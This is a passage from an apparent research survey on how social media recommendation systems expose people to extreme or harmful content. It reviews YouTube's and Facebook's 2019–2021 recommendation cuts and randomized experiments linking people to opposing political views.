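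Those who rely on viewing records reply that audits show only that recommendations can lead people to harmful content, not that they commonly do. Very few people behave like a puppet account that watches 100 partisan videos in a row and then accepts every suggestion, since news of any kind made up only 11% of YouTube viewing in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' records. Far-right viewers arrive from other sites, subscribe to channels and read similar material elsewhere. Far-right videos do not depend on recommendations more than mainstream videos do, and they do not become more common as a session goes on. Both patterns would be expected if recommendations were the main cause of far-right viewing.

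The most plausible explanation for YouTube since 2019 is that recommendations rarely introduce people to extreme channels but keep suggesting extreme videos to those who already watch them, which would make the two sets of findings compatible. This may not apply to TikTok or Instagram, where the feed determines nearly everything a person sees and subscriptions matter less. The strongest viewing records come from YouTube on desktop computers, so they can't establish whether the same pattern holds for short-video feeds on phones. They also don't show whether recommended videos change anyone's views, which randomized studies such as *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* address.

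### The amplification paradox

Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, offer an explanation for the conflict. They use a simulation to study why the algorithm doesn't drive people's consumption of extreme content if it favours that content. The simulation has 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. Each item has a utility for each user, which is how much that user would value it. Extreme items are very valuable to a few users and nearly worthless to the rest. The recommender suggests 20 items at a time, based on what people with similar histories have consumed.

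In the first test, users picked suggestions at random, as audit bots do. Those who started with one far-right item saw the far-right share of their suggestions grow from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. Users who started in the centre also saw more and more extreme items. The second test used the same recommender, but users were more likely to pick items they valued. Those who started in the centre rarely saw or chose extreme items. On average, users consumed extreme content less often than they would have if they had chosen from the whole catalogue according to their own tastes.

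In the model, extreme items behave this way because they have a small audience, not because of their politics. The same would happen with videos on other subjects with small audiences, such as Japanese carpentry.

The researchers call the model something like an existence proof, since it shows that one simple mechanism could produce both findings. They tried only one set of parameters. More importantly, tastes in the model never change, whereas the fear about radicalization is that watching changes them. In Chee and colleagues' simulation, a recommender that suits people's current tastes can do more harm later. The paradox explains why audits and viewing records differ at a given moment, but it can't rule out a slow change in what people want.

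### What this means for random-walk scores

The random walk used to calculate the segregation score and total exposure ignores viewers' preferences, as the bots do, so its estimates can be too high or too low. Suppose a list has 20 suggestions, four of them extreme, and the platform replaces one extreme video with an ordinary one. For this example, the table compares a random clicker with two viewers who choose in proportion to how much they value each video.

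| Viewer | Chance of an extreme click before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 20% | 15% |
| Values ordinary videos ten times as much | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Values extreme videos ten times as much | 71% | 64% |

The random walk overstates the risk for most people and understates it for the few who seek extreme videos. It also predicts that the swap will remove a quarter of extreme clicks, but the swap removes only about a tenth of those made by devoted viewers, who do most of the extreme viewing.

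The benefit of rewiring also depends on session length. Coupette and colleagues' main result assumes sessions of 20 videos, but in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' records, 80% of sessions had a single video and the average was about 2.5. In the four-video example about vaccines, replacing the link from the false claim to the call for harassment prevents 1.4 harmful views per session when sessions average ten videos, but only 0.17 when they average 2.5.

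Chen and colleagues' records also make the long harmful runs in Fabbri and colleagues' graphs look unrealistic. In those records, about half of the suggestions next to alternative and extremist videos led to ordinary ones, so a viewer who picked among them at random would watch about two potentially harmful videos in a row on average, not hundreds. Some videos could lead to much longer runs than the average, and the two studies define harm differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

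Some evidence supports the graph approach. Roth, Mazières and Menezes (2020), in *Tubes & Bubbles*, collected the unpersonalized suggestions beside 684 YouTube videos about every ten minutes for almost two weeks. Each video had a core of 20 to 30 suggestions that kept returning and changed only slowly, so it is reasonable to treat such a graph as fixed for a day or two. But two sensible measures of confinement gave conflicting results. Around popular videos, fewer different videos were within reach, yet random walks tended to visit a more varied set.

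The score would be better if researchers simulated viewers with preferences, session lengths and starting points taken from real viewing records. They could then choose swaps for the people who see harmful suggestions, rather than for an average visitor whom few real people resemble.

### What platforms measure themselves

Platforms can see every view, so they could answer many of these questions directly, but the best-known figures they publish don't answer them. YouTube's violative view rate is the share of video views that go to videos breaking its rules, estimated from a sample of videos that reviewers check. Meta's prevalence is a similar estimate for Facebook and Instagram, but it counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not the person reads it. Prevalence is therefore closer to measuring what people see, the second stage, while the violative view rate is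 closer to measuring what they watch on one platform.

Prevalence and the violative view rate have an advantage over a count of deleted posts, because a post that nobody saw doesn't add to them. But they count only violations of the company's own rules. Many Alt-lite and "alternative" videos break no rule, so rewiring could halve people's exposure to them without affecting the violative view rate. The rules can also change. In January 2025, as Harrison Dupré notes, Meta announced that it was lifting restrictions on some topics. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, so prevalence can fall while the feed stays the same.

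An overall rate also doesn't show who sees the harmful content. If 1,000 people watch 100 videos each and 100 of those views are of videos that break the rules, the rate is 0.1%, whether 100 people saw one such video each or one person watched all 100. Neither rate separates views that began with a recommendation from those that began with a search, a subscription or an outside link, so neither shows how much harm rewiring could prevent.

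## What happened when platforms cut recommendations of harmful content

Large platforms have come closest to rewiring when they stopped recommending some content without deleting it. YouTube did this with "borderline" videos in 2019, and Facebook did it with political groups in 2020. In both cases, the public evidence is a before-and-after comparison, which can't fully separate the effect of the change from other things happening at the time.

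### What YouTube announced and reported

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline content and content that could misinform users in harmful ways". Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false accounts of 9/11. The videos stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content and began with a very small set of videos in the United States. It trained its recommendation software on human evaluators' ratings of videos.

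Cutting recommendations of a video removes most of the links that lead to it in the recommendation graph, and something else fills each empty slot. The algorithms developed by Fabbri and colleagues and by Coupette and colleagues choose the replacement. YouTube didn't specify one in its announcement, but later wrote that it would start recommending more videos from authoritative sources, such as major news channels.

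In June 2019, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that US watch time from recommendations of this content had fallen by over 50%. The version on Google's India blog, Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), gives the same percentage for the number of views instead of watch time. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported an average drop of 70% in US watch time from "non-subscribed recommendations" of this content, based on a comparison of four weeks in September and October with January.

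This figure leaves out search, links from other sites and, apparently, recommendations from channels the viewer subscribes to. Suppose Americans watched 100 hours of borderline videos, 40 through non-subscribed recommendations. A 70% cut would remove 28 hours and leave 72. If viewers then watched half of the lost hours through search, the total would be 86 hours, but YouTube could still report a 70% drop. Leaving out subscriptions matters because subscribers did most of the viewing of alternative and extremist channels in Chen and colleagues' records.

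The only figures for the change in watch time come from YouTube itself. They cover consumption through just one route on one platform, so they fall short of the third stage. YouTube also made more than 30 changes to its recommendations during the year, so the 70% change can't be credited to any one of them. It was also changing how it judged success. The Star's *To answer critics, YouTube tries a new metric* (2019) describes a new internal measure, "quality watch time", meant to identify videos that do more than keep people watching.

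### An outside check on the recommendations

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, checked whether the recommendations had changed. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the newest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 "watch next" suggestions. They kept the 1,000 most recommended videos each day, which gave them more than eight million recommendations. They then used a program to estimate how likely each video was to promote a conspiracy theory, based on its title, description, transcript and comments. When they checked the program by hand, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial videos.

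The share of YouTube recommendations that were conspiratorial peaked at almost 10% around the end of 2018. It began to fall steadily in April 2019, briefly reached 3% in early June, and then partly rebounded. Faddoul and colleagues gave more weight to suggestions beside popular videos, because more people see them. By this measure, conspiratorial recommendations were only 40% less common at the end of the study than when YouTube announced the change.

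Some of YouTube's 70% drop might have happened without any intervention, because the company compared the autumn with January, which came soon after an unusual boom in conspiracy recommendations.

YouTube's cuts were uneven. Ten channels supplied more than 20% of all conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 but less than 0.5% later. The share from five other channels, including Fox News and Science Channel, rose from under 0.5% to 25%. Faddoul and colleagues found few recommendations of videos about the three subjects YouTube had named (flat-earth claims, miracle cures and 9/11). But YouTube still recommended videos about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret group controlling the US government.

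The rise of the five channels looks like one set of conspiracy videos filling the slots that another had lost, but some of the rise may be a labelling error. Comments influenced the program's score more than anything else, so an ordinary report about UFOs could look conspiratorial if believers commented on it. A later study found 28 of the flagged videos on mainstream news channels. Most were about UFOs, including one titled "Neil deGrasse Tyson: UFO doesn't mean aliens".

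This audit measures the second stage, what the platform shows people, but only for a visitor with no viewing history. Faddoul and colleagues point out that personalized recommendations may not have changed at the same pace, and people who have already watched conspiracy videos are the most likely to be shown more.

Recommendations of political channels dropped faster. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) summarizes Suzor's 2019 report on the "Alternative Influence Network", a set of politically extreme channels. Their share of recommendations fell from 7.8% in the first two weeks of February 2019 to 0.4% in the two weeks after 15 February. A drop this sudden is hard to explain by changing tastes. It also came before Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' crawl, which may partly explain why their simulated viewers so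 rarely reached the Alt-right through video suggestions. The YouTube rewiring experiments therefore used data from after YouTube had already made its own cuts.

### Whether people shared the videos elsewhere

YouTube's change might have had little effect on the spread of conspiracy videos if people mostly find them through links on other sites. Buntain and colleagues therefore counted links to YouTube in a sample of 827 million tweets and in 79 million Reddit posts from the four months before and after the announcement. They tracked the conspiracy videos that Faddoul and colleagues had flagged, all videos from 80 channels that had posted many of them, videos from the Alternative Influence Network, and mainstream news videos for comparison.

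| Videos | Change in share of YouTube links on Twitter | Change on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conspiracy videos | −21% | −41% |
| All videos from conspiracy channels | +29% | +5% |
| Alternative Influence Network | −5% | −19% |
| Mainstream news | +46% | +19% |

Averages like these can hide a gradual change, so the researchers also fitted an interrupted time series, which looks for a break in a trend at a known date:

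$$\ln(v_{g,t}+1) = \beta_1 \ln(v_t+1) + \beta_2 \ln(v_{g,t-1}+1) + \beta_3 T_t + \beta_4 d_t$$

Here v_{g,t} is the number of links to videos in group g on day t, and v_t is the number of links to any of the YouTube videos. T switches from 0 to 1 at the announcement, so β₃ measures a sudden jump, and d is the number of days since the announcement, so β₄ measures an effect that builds over time. For the flagged videos, β₄ was −0.0079 on Twitter and −0.0059 on Reddit, or roughly 0.7% fewer links each day. Links to the Alternative Influence Network's videos declined about half as fast. Links to videos from the conspiracy channels showed no such trend, but on Reddit they jumped by about 16%.

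Buntain and colleagues suggest two explanations for the jump. The channels may have switched to milder material that YouTube would still recommend, or YouTube may have replaced the worst videos with less extreme ones from the same channels.

The way the researchers chose the videos could also explain some of the contrast. A video got onto the flagged list only if YouTube had recommended it often, so fewer new videos would have joined the list once YouTube cut back. Because people tend to share videos while they are new, links to the listed videos could have fallen even if people shared new conspiracy videos as much as before. The sample of 80 channels has the opposite problem, because it leaves out any channels that had closed before the researchers collected their videos.

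The equation also has no term for a trend that began before the announcement, so its estimate of the effect of YouTube's change could include a decline already under way. Buntain and colleagues cite evidence that interest in far-right alternative channels had peaked in 2017. A week after the announcement, YouTube also removed a feature that automatically tweeted creators' new videos, and links to YouTube on Twitter dropped sharply. The researchers controlled for the total number of YouTube links to account for this, and the flagged videos also declined on Reddit, which the feature did not affect.

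The study uses data from outside YouTube, as the third stage requires, but it counts shares rather than views, and a video could lose half its links without losing any viewers. It also leaves out Facebook, where people may share such videos in private groups.

Buntain and colleagues nevertheless argue that reducing recommendations may work better than deletion. In May 2020, YouTube removed *Plandemic*, a documentary that made false claims about COVID-19. People reposted copies for the rest of the month, and some shared it from BitChute, a video site with little moderation. Leaving the video up without recommending it might have prevented this, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

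### Facebook's group recommendations

*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) made public an internal Facebook presentation from 2016. The presentation reported extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups and stated that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of these joins came from two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

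This is the most direct evidence that recommendations led people to extremist communities, but it is the company's own figure, and the published account doesn't describe how Facebook calculated it. If "due to" means that someone clicked a recommendation before joining, some of those people would have found the group anyway. A comparison with non-extremist groups, such as gardening groups, would also help. If recommendations produced 64% of those joins too, they didn't favour extremism in particular, though removing recommendations could still have slowed its growth.

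Facebook's head of integrity replied the next day in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020). Rosen wrote that the company had stopped recommending groups that repeatedly broke its rules or shared false stories, but gave no figures for how many fewer recommendations people saw.

Before the November 2020 US election, Facebook temporarily stopped recommending political groups to American users. In January 2021 it made the halt permanent and, as Fox News reported, extended it worldwide. Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued 'Groups,' Now Plans Overhaul*, lists other restrictions introduced alongside it: a daily cap on invitations, an end to previews of group posts for prospective members, and a freeze on comment threads that repeatedly triggered filters for hate speech or violence. After the Capitol riot, Facebook also deleted more groups and stopped recommending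 any group less than 21 days old. A fall in extremist membership after January 2021 could have come from any of these measures or from the end of the election.

The Facebook group "Stop the Steal", which organized protests against the election result, gained 361,000 members in less than 24 hours with no promotion from the platform's algorithms, according to Horwitz. It would therefore have had no incoming links on a graph of recommendations.

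### Whether the halt held

The Markup, a news organization, checked whether Facebook was keeping to the halt by using a paid panel of users whose browsers automatically sent it the recommendations they received. Its *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) reports that in December 2020, two months into the halt, 12 of the 100 groups recommended most often to its 1,900 panelists were political. Of the groups recommended most often to Trump voters on the panel, almost a quarter were political.

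*Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (The Markup, 2021) explains why Facebook kept recommending political groups. Facebook classified a group as political by its posts and views over the previous seven days, so a group that spent a week on other subjects dropped off the list of political groups and could be recommended again. When the group returned to politics, it went back on the list, but some servers and phones kept using old recommendations for another day or two. About 12% of the list turned over in this way, and by Facebook's own count, this turnover accounted for almost 90% of the times people saw a political group recommended.

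Fabbri and colleagues had warned that a live system might restore a link their algorithm had removed. At Facebook, a label that kept changing was enough to cause this, even without the recommender learning anything.

Facebook changed its process in late January, and The Markup tested it again from February to June. The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021) found only one political group in the top 100, but just under a third of the 2,315 panelists had been recommended at least one. Facebook replied that those groups made up just 0.2% of the groups recommended to the panel.

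Both figures can be right. The panel received more than 460,000 group recommendations, or about 200 per person. If each had a 0.2% chance of being for a political group, the chance of receiving at least one would be

$$1 - 0.998^{200} \approx 33\%$$

A filter that works 99.8% of the time can therefore still fail a third of users within four months. The average rate is a reasonable guide if the danger comes from repeated exposure, but the share of users affected matters more if a single suggestion may do harm by leading someone to join a group and see its posts every day.

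The fall from 12 groups to one is good evidence that Facebook's repairs reduced what people were shown, the second stage. It is weaker evidence about the halt itself, because The Markup's first published count came after the halt had begun. Counting political groups is also only a rough measure of harmful ones, since the political groups recommended to the panel included a Barack Obama fan club as well as groups whose members called for violence. Neither Facebook's statements nor The Markup's tests showed whether fewer people joined extremist groups.

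Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since changed course. *How Meta's content moderation changes will put more politics in your feed* (Combs, 2025) reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January 2025, "We're bringing back civic content." The September 2025 version of Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* lists "Groups You Should Join" among the places where Meta may recommend political content. An earlier version, *Approach to political content*, didn't mention that feature, one of the two blamed in the 2016 presentation. The new wording appears to end the halt, although Meta doesn't say so directly or give figures on how exposure has changed.

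### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children. Under Article 34, they must consider how the design of their recommender systems affects those risks. Article 35 requires them to respond with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing their recommender systems.

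Neither article specifies how to measure exposure or how much a company must reduce it. A company could therefore support its case with a figure like YouTube's 70%, even though that figure leaves out several ways users can reach the same videos.

Article 38 requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. This lets people avoid personalized recommendations, but the alternative can still recommend harmful content. Faddoul and colleagues collected recommendations that were not personalized, and at the peak almost one in ten was for a conspiracy video.

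## Experiments that changed whom people follow or connect with

Researchers have run several randomized experiments on social platforms, mostly by linking people to accounts with opposing political views. Because chance decides who gets a new link, these experiments have a comparison group, which YouTube and Facebook lacked when they made changes for whole countries at once. They are the closest tests of link insertion on people, but none steered people away from content labelled harmful, so they are better evidence about connecting political opponents than about reducing exposure to harm.

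### Following back a stranger from the other party

Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (2021), measured how much party affects whether Twitter users follow back an account that follows them. They created eight accounts that looked human and were almost identical except for the party they supported and how strongly. The accounts followed 842 randomly assigned users who had retweeted Fox News or the left-leaning channel MSNBC. The researchers had planned to follow 6,000 users over two weeks, but Twitter blocked the accounts from following more after two days.

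Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party, a gap of 9.3 percentage points. These figures imply that about 14% followed back an account from their own party and about 5% followed back one from the other party. Democrats and Republicans behaved alike, and how strongly the account supported its party made no clear difference. Because the accounts were strangers with matching profiles, shared friends and the platform's suggestions can't explain the gap. Some homophily would therefore remain even if a recommender ignored politics.

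*Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media* (Mosleh, Martel and Rand, 2024) used a larger experiment to examine why people prefer to connect with members of their own party. In early 2023, six accounts followed 3,013 politically active Twitter users over two weeks. Three accounts looked human and three were openly bots, and each set had a Democrat, a Republican and a neutral account. The same-party advantage was 17.9 percentage points for the human-looking accounts but only 4.7 for the bots, although people in a separate test had expected both kinds to post equally useful content. This suggests that users care more about whom they connect with than about what they will read. However, few people followed the bots, which limited how large the bots' same-party advantage could be. When the researchers compared relative rates instead, the difference between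 human-looking accounts and bots was only just statistically significant.

For human-looking accounts, the same-party advantage came about equally from users favoring their own side and avoiding the other. Users followed back same-party accounts 8.1 percentage points more often than neutral ones, and other-party accounts 9.9 points less often.

Mosleh and colleagues also asked 990 people with Twitter accounts how they would respond to an imaginary new follower. Those with more extreme positions on issues were about as willing as others to follow back someone from their own party, but less willing to follow back a neutral account or one from the opposing party. This supports weighting each link by its chance of acceptance, as ROV-AP does.

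### How many suggestions one link takes

The follow-back rates give a rough idea of how many suggestions a platform would have to make:

$$\mathrm{suggestions\ needed} = \frac{\mathrm{links\ wanted}}{\mathrm{acceptance\ rate}}$$

At a follow-back rate of 5%, 100 new cross-party links take 2,000 suggestions, compared with about 710 for same-party links at 14%. The cross-party figure is imprecise because it rests on few follow-backs. If other-party accounts followed half of the 842 users, only about 21 people followed back. Sampling error alone would then allow a rate anywhere from 3% to 7%, so the 100 links could take between about 1,400 and 3,300 suggestions.

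If people accepted suggestions at the same 5% rate, a platform would need to make 800 to 5,800 suggestions per topic to get the 40 to 290 links that Garimella and colleagues added, and it couldn't choose which ones they accepted.

Two-way links are even harder to create because both people have to agree. The experimental accounts had already followed the user, so only the user had to agree. If a platform suggests two opponents to each other and each independently has a 5% chance of accepting, both will accept 0.25% of the time. Creating 100 mutual links would then take about 40,000 suggestions.

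Users accept suggestions of people from their own party more often, so a recommender that suggests both parties equally will still create mostly same-party links. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 suggestions, half of them people from the user's own party and half opponents. Users accept about 70 of the first group and 25 of the second, so only 26% of the new links cross party lines. To split the new links evenly, the platform would have to make about 74% of its suggestions cross-party.

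These rates may differ for a platform's own suggestions. Being followed first encourages people to follow back, so a suggestion alone might do worse. But the experimental accounts were strangers, and a recommender might do better by choosing opponents who share a user's hobbies or friends. The 2023 experiment also doesn't show how long people keep the links they accept, because the researchers removed each connection as soon as they had recorded it.

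### From a subscription to an attitude

People seem to accept news outlets from the other political side more readily than strangers from that side. For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) recruited 37,494 American Facebook users through advertisements in February and March 2018. At the end of a survey, Levy offered a randomly chosen third of them up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and *The New York Times*. Another third were offered up to four conservative outlets, such as Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*, and the rest were offered nothing. Participants could subscribe with one click on Facebook's ordinary "Like Page" button. Levy told them that they might encounter new perspectives but didn't pay them to subscribe.

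When the outlets matched their politics, 59% of participants subscribed to at least one, compared with 48% when the outlets opposed their politics. Each person in that 48% accepted at least one of four offers, so the acceptance rate per offer for opposing outlets was at least 12%, more than double the cross-party rate on Twitter. Participants preferred outlets that they knew and considered moderate, which suggests that a platform could raise acceptance by offering such outlets. Participants had agreed to take a survey about news, so they may have been unusually willing to subscribe.

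Levy then found that Facebook's algorithm showed people who had subscribed to opposing outlets substantially fewer posts from those outlets than it showed subscribers to like-minded outlets. A graph score that gives every new link the same probability would therefore overstate the benefit of links to opposing outlets.

The posts that did appear changed what people read. A browser extension recorded the news sites that 1,835 participants visited. Over two weeks, the sites visited by people offered liberal outlets and by people offered conservative ones differed in slant by 14% of the usual difference between liberals and conservatives. Participants didn't offset this by reading more from their own side elsewhere. These records come close to the third stage because they cover news sites outside Facebook, but they miss phones and other browsers and measure political slant instead of harm.

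About two months after the offer, 17,635 participants answered a final survey. Those offered opposing outlets had slightly lower affective polarization than those offered like-minded ones, by 0.03 standard deviations. Among people who subscribed because of the offer, Levy estimates the difference at 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of hostility to about the 48th. On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees of warmth, the unpaid offer narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 0.58 degrees. That equals about 6% to 15% of the gap's growth between 1996 and 2016, which was 3.8 to 10.5 degrees depending on the sample.

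Opinions about issues and politicians didn't measurably change. Fewer than half of the original participants completed the final survey, and people who had received no offer were somewhat more likely to complete it. Levy therefore relies on comparing the two groups that received offers, which had similar dropout rates. This leaves some doubt about whether the opposing outlets reduced hostility or the like-minded ones increased it, though comparisons with the group that received no offer suggest that the opposing outlets reduced it.

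### When Republicans moved further away

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that showing people opposing views can backfire. In October 2017, the researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot that would retweet 24 messages a day for a month. They didn't reveal that the messages would come from politicians, commentators, media organizations and campaign groups on the other political side. About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans who received the offer accepted. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the messages.

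The researchers measured policy opinions with ten statements, scored from 1 (liberal) to 7 (conservative). Republicans invited to follow the liberal bot became 0.12 points (about 0.11 standard deviations) more conservative than other Republicans. Democrats invited to follow the conservative bot became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The estimated effect on Republicans rises to 0.60 points for those who answered every weekly question correctly, and reports of the study often emphasize this larger number. The increase mostly reflects the method of calculation, rather than a stronger reaction caused by paying more attention. The researchers took the average effect on everyone they invited and attributed it to a smaller group. For example, 121 of the 316 invited Republicans, or 38%, answered some of the questions correctly. Dividing the average effect of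 0.12 by 0.38 gives 0.31, the published effect for that group. This method produces a larger estimate for a smaller group even if close attention made no difference.

Bail and colleagues couldn't identify what caused the reaction. Republicans may have responded to seeing more politics of any kind, or to seeing more messages from women and ethnic minorities, whom the liberal bot also retweeted.

### Four months of following creators

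*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, the researchers encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded video creators suited to their interests. For some, these creators mostly covered politics. For others, they mainly made videos about subjects such as food or fashion but occasionally discussed policy. A placebo group was encouraged to follow creators who avoided politics, and a control group got no suggestions.

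The encouragement also varied in strength. Some participants received only the recommendations, some could earn $1 for each creator they followed, and some could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about the videos. When the researchers paid for follows, 69% of participants proved they had followed all five creators. Recommendations alone increased viewing modestly, but participants offered quizzes reported watching 11 to 15 more videos from each creator than the control group, so the main results concern the quiz group.

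Compared with the placebo group, participants assigned quizzes and progressive creators became more liberal on policy by about 0.1 standard deviations and more favourable towards the Democratic Party. In January, when the researchers let participants choose causes for donations, these groups favoured liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points more than the control and placebo groups did. The creators didn't measurably affect whether people voted or protested. Effects tended to be larger among people whose existing views conflicted with the progressive content, so the content didn't backfire with them.

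The placebo group shifted too, becoming more conservative than the control group. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the quizzes led people to spend about 10% more time on social media when right-leaning material was becoming more common there. If this is right, a link to harmless content can increase exposure to everything else in the feed by making people stay longer. Total exposure doesn't capture this effect because it holds the stopping probability constant. If sessions grew by 10% and the harmful share of videos stayed the same, people would see 10% more harmful videos.

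Some of the researchers managed a programme that supported many of the creators, but only the academic members of the team collected and analysed the data. All the political creators leaned the same way, so the experiment shows that new links can persuade people, but not that they can bring opponents together. Persuasion can also move opponents further apart, as when a liberal becomes more liberal.

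### Why the Twitter and Facebook results seem to disagree

Bail and colleagues found that links to political opponents moved Republicans further from their opponents' views, while Levy found that such links slightly reduced hostility. The two experiments differ in at least five ways that could explain the different results, and the creator experiment helps test these explanations.

| | Bail and colleagues | Levy | Chmel and colleagues |
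|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Politicians, commentators, media and campaign groups | Large news outlets | Creators matched to people's interests |
| Dose | 24 messages a day for a month | Posts that Facebook chose to show over about two months | 11–15 extra videos per creator over four months |
| Choice | Paid, content not disclosed | Unpaid, outlets named | Paid through quizzes, creators named |
| Population | Partisans who often used Twitter | Facebook users, leaning liberal | Adults aged 18–45, leaning Democratic |
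| Measure | Opinions on policy | Opinions and feelings towards parties | Opinions, party ratings and donations |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from using different measures. Levy's positive result is about feelings towards the parties, whereas Bail and colleagues report opinions on policy. Levy found no clear change in opinions in either direction, and Bail and colleagues found none among Democrats. The remaining disagreement is about Republicans' opinions, but Levy's result doesn't rule out a backfire there, because Levy tested whether conservative outlets left participants as a whole more conservative than liberal outlets did. If liberal outlets made Republicans more conservative and other people more liberal, the two changes could cancel out.

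Heavy exposure is an unlikely explanation. The Twitter bot sent about 720 messages in a month, far more than most people would see from a few outlets on Facebook. But participants in the creator experiment watched 55 to 75 extra videos, took quizzes to make them pay attention, and moved towards the creators' views.

Payment alone is also an unlikely explanation, since the quizzes paid more than the Twitter study did. It may have mattered more that the Twitter participants didn't know what they were agreeing to. They discovered the bot's politics only after following it and then had a financial reason to keep reading, whereas Levy's participants could refuse an outlet they disliked.

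Differences in who the messages came from are a plausible reason for the different results. Bail and colleagues note that politicians and other elites are more polarized than ordinary voters, and that hostility to elites may have made the reaction worse. In the creator experiment, persuasion was strongest among people who trusted their creators and felt connected to them. But the researchers didn't randomize trust, and people may come to trust creators because they already find them persuasive.

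Differences in population could matter if Republicans react more strongly than Democrats, as Bail and colleagues predicted before the experiment. Their evidence is suggestive. The backfire was 0.12 points among Republicans and 0.02 among Democrats, a difference of about 1.9 standard errors when calculated from the published statistics, which is just short of the usual threshold for significance. The Republican result comes from only 542 people, so chance may have exaggerated it.

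The results probably differ because of both what the studies measured and whose posts people saw, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. A clearer test could randomly assign people to follow politicians or news outlets from the other side, with and without payment, and ask everyone the same questions about policy and parties. Levy's design is the closest to what a platform would do, because people knew what they were accepting and could ignore it. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that exposure to opposing views backfires. It also gives little support to the large shifts in opinion in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, where a single link brought Ana and Ben two thirds of the way to agreement.

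### Randomizing recommendations across a whole platform

In all of these experiments, outsiders offered people a small set of accounts. LinkedIn instead experimented with its own recommender. Between 2015 and 2019, it randomly assigned users to different versions of "People You May Know", the algorithm that suggests professional contacts. Some versions led people to form more weak ties, meaning connections to people with whom they shared few contacts or rarely exchanged messages. The 2015 experiment covered more than four million people. The 2019 experiments covered more than 16 million, who formed about two billion new connections.

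Researchers measured whether connections led to jobs, counting a success when someone joined a company where a contact already worked, at least a year after the two had connected. Moderately weak ties helped most when tie strength was measured by the number of shared contacts, while the weakest ties helped most when it was measured by the frequency of messages. The results show that a company can randomly vary link recommendations for millions of people and track the consequences for years, but they don't show how new links affect political attitudes or exposure to harmful content.

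The feature that LinkedIn varied is also the one that Santos and colleagues simulated when they predicted that connecting people with few shared contacts would moderate opinions. A social platform could test this prediction by repeating LinkedIn's design and surveying users about politics. It would need a large sample, because the effects are likely to be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, like Levy's, the number of people in each of two groups would have to be about

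$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.03^2} \approx 17{,}400$$

Asking the same questions before the experiment would reduce this number, because earlier answers help predict later ones. The interference between groups that Pappalardo and colleagues warn about would be harder to deal with, because every accepted suggestion also gives someone else a new contact.

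## Experiments that changed what the feed shows

Nobody appears to have published a trial of a graph-rewiring algorithm on a live platform. Fabbri and colleagues tested theirs on recorded graphs, and Coupette and colleagues used recorded and synthetic ones. The closest evidence comes from randomized experiments that left people's follows and friendships alone but changed which posts or videos reached them. In some experiments the platform changed its own software, while in others participants installed a browser extension that hid or reordered posts after the platform had sent them. The extensions didn't need the platform's cooperation, but they worked only on computers, not in phone apps.

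### Random posts in place of personalized ones

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. An Indian short-video platform with about 200 million users switched off personalization for two million of them and left it on for a comparison group of six million. The platform normally represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers. From February to December 2023, it instead gave each treated user random numbers close to the average, so they saw a random selection of what an average user might see. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users of the Hindi version. A post counted as toxic if Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, scored its text above 0.2 out of 1.

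In the first month, treated users saw 27% fewer toxic posts than the comparison group, or about 14 instead of 19. They also viewed 14% fewer posts of any kind and spent 35% less time on the app. Kalra attributes the fall in toxic views mainly to people with a taste for such posts using the app less. The averages suggest that lower use explains only about half of it:

$$0.73 \approx 0.86 \times 0.85$$

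Views of toxic posts fell to 73% of their usual level while total views fell to 86%, so the toxic share of what people saw must have fallen to about 85% of its usual level. This estimate is rough because the heaviest viewers of toxic posts cut back the most.

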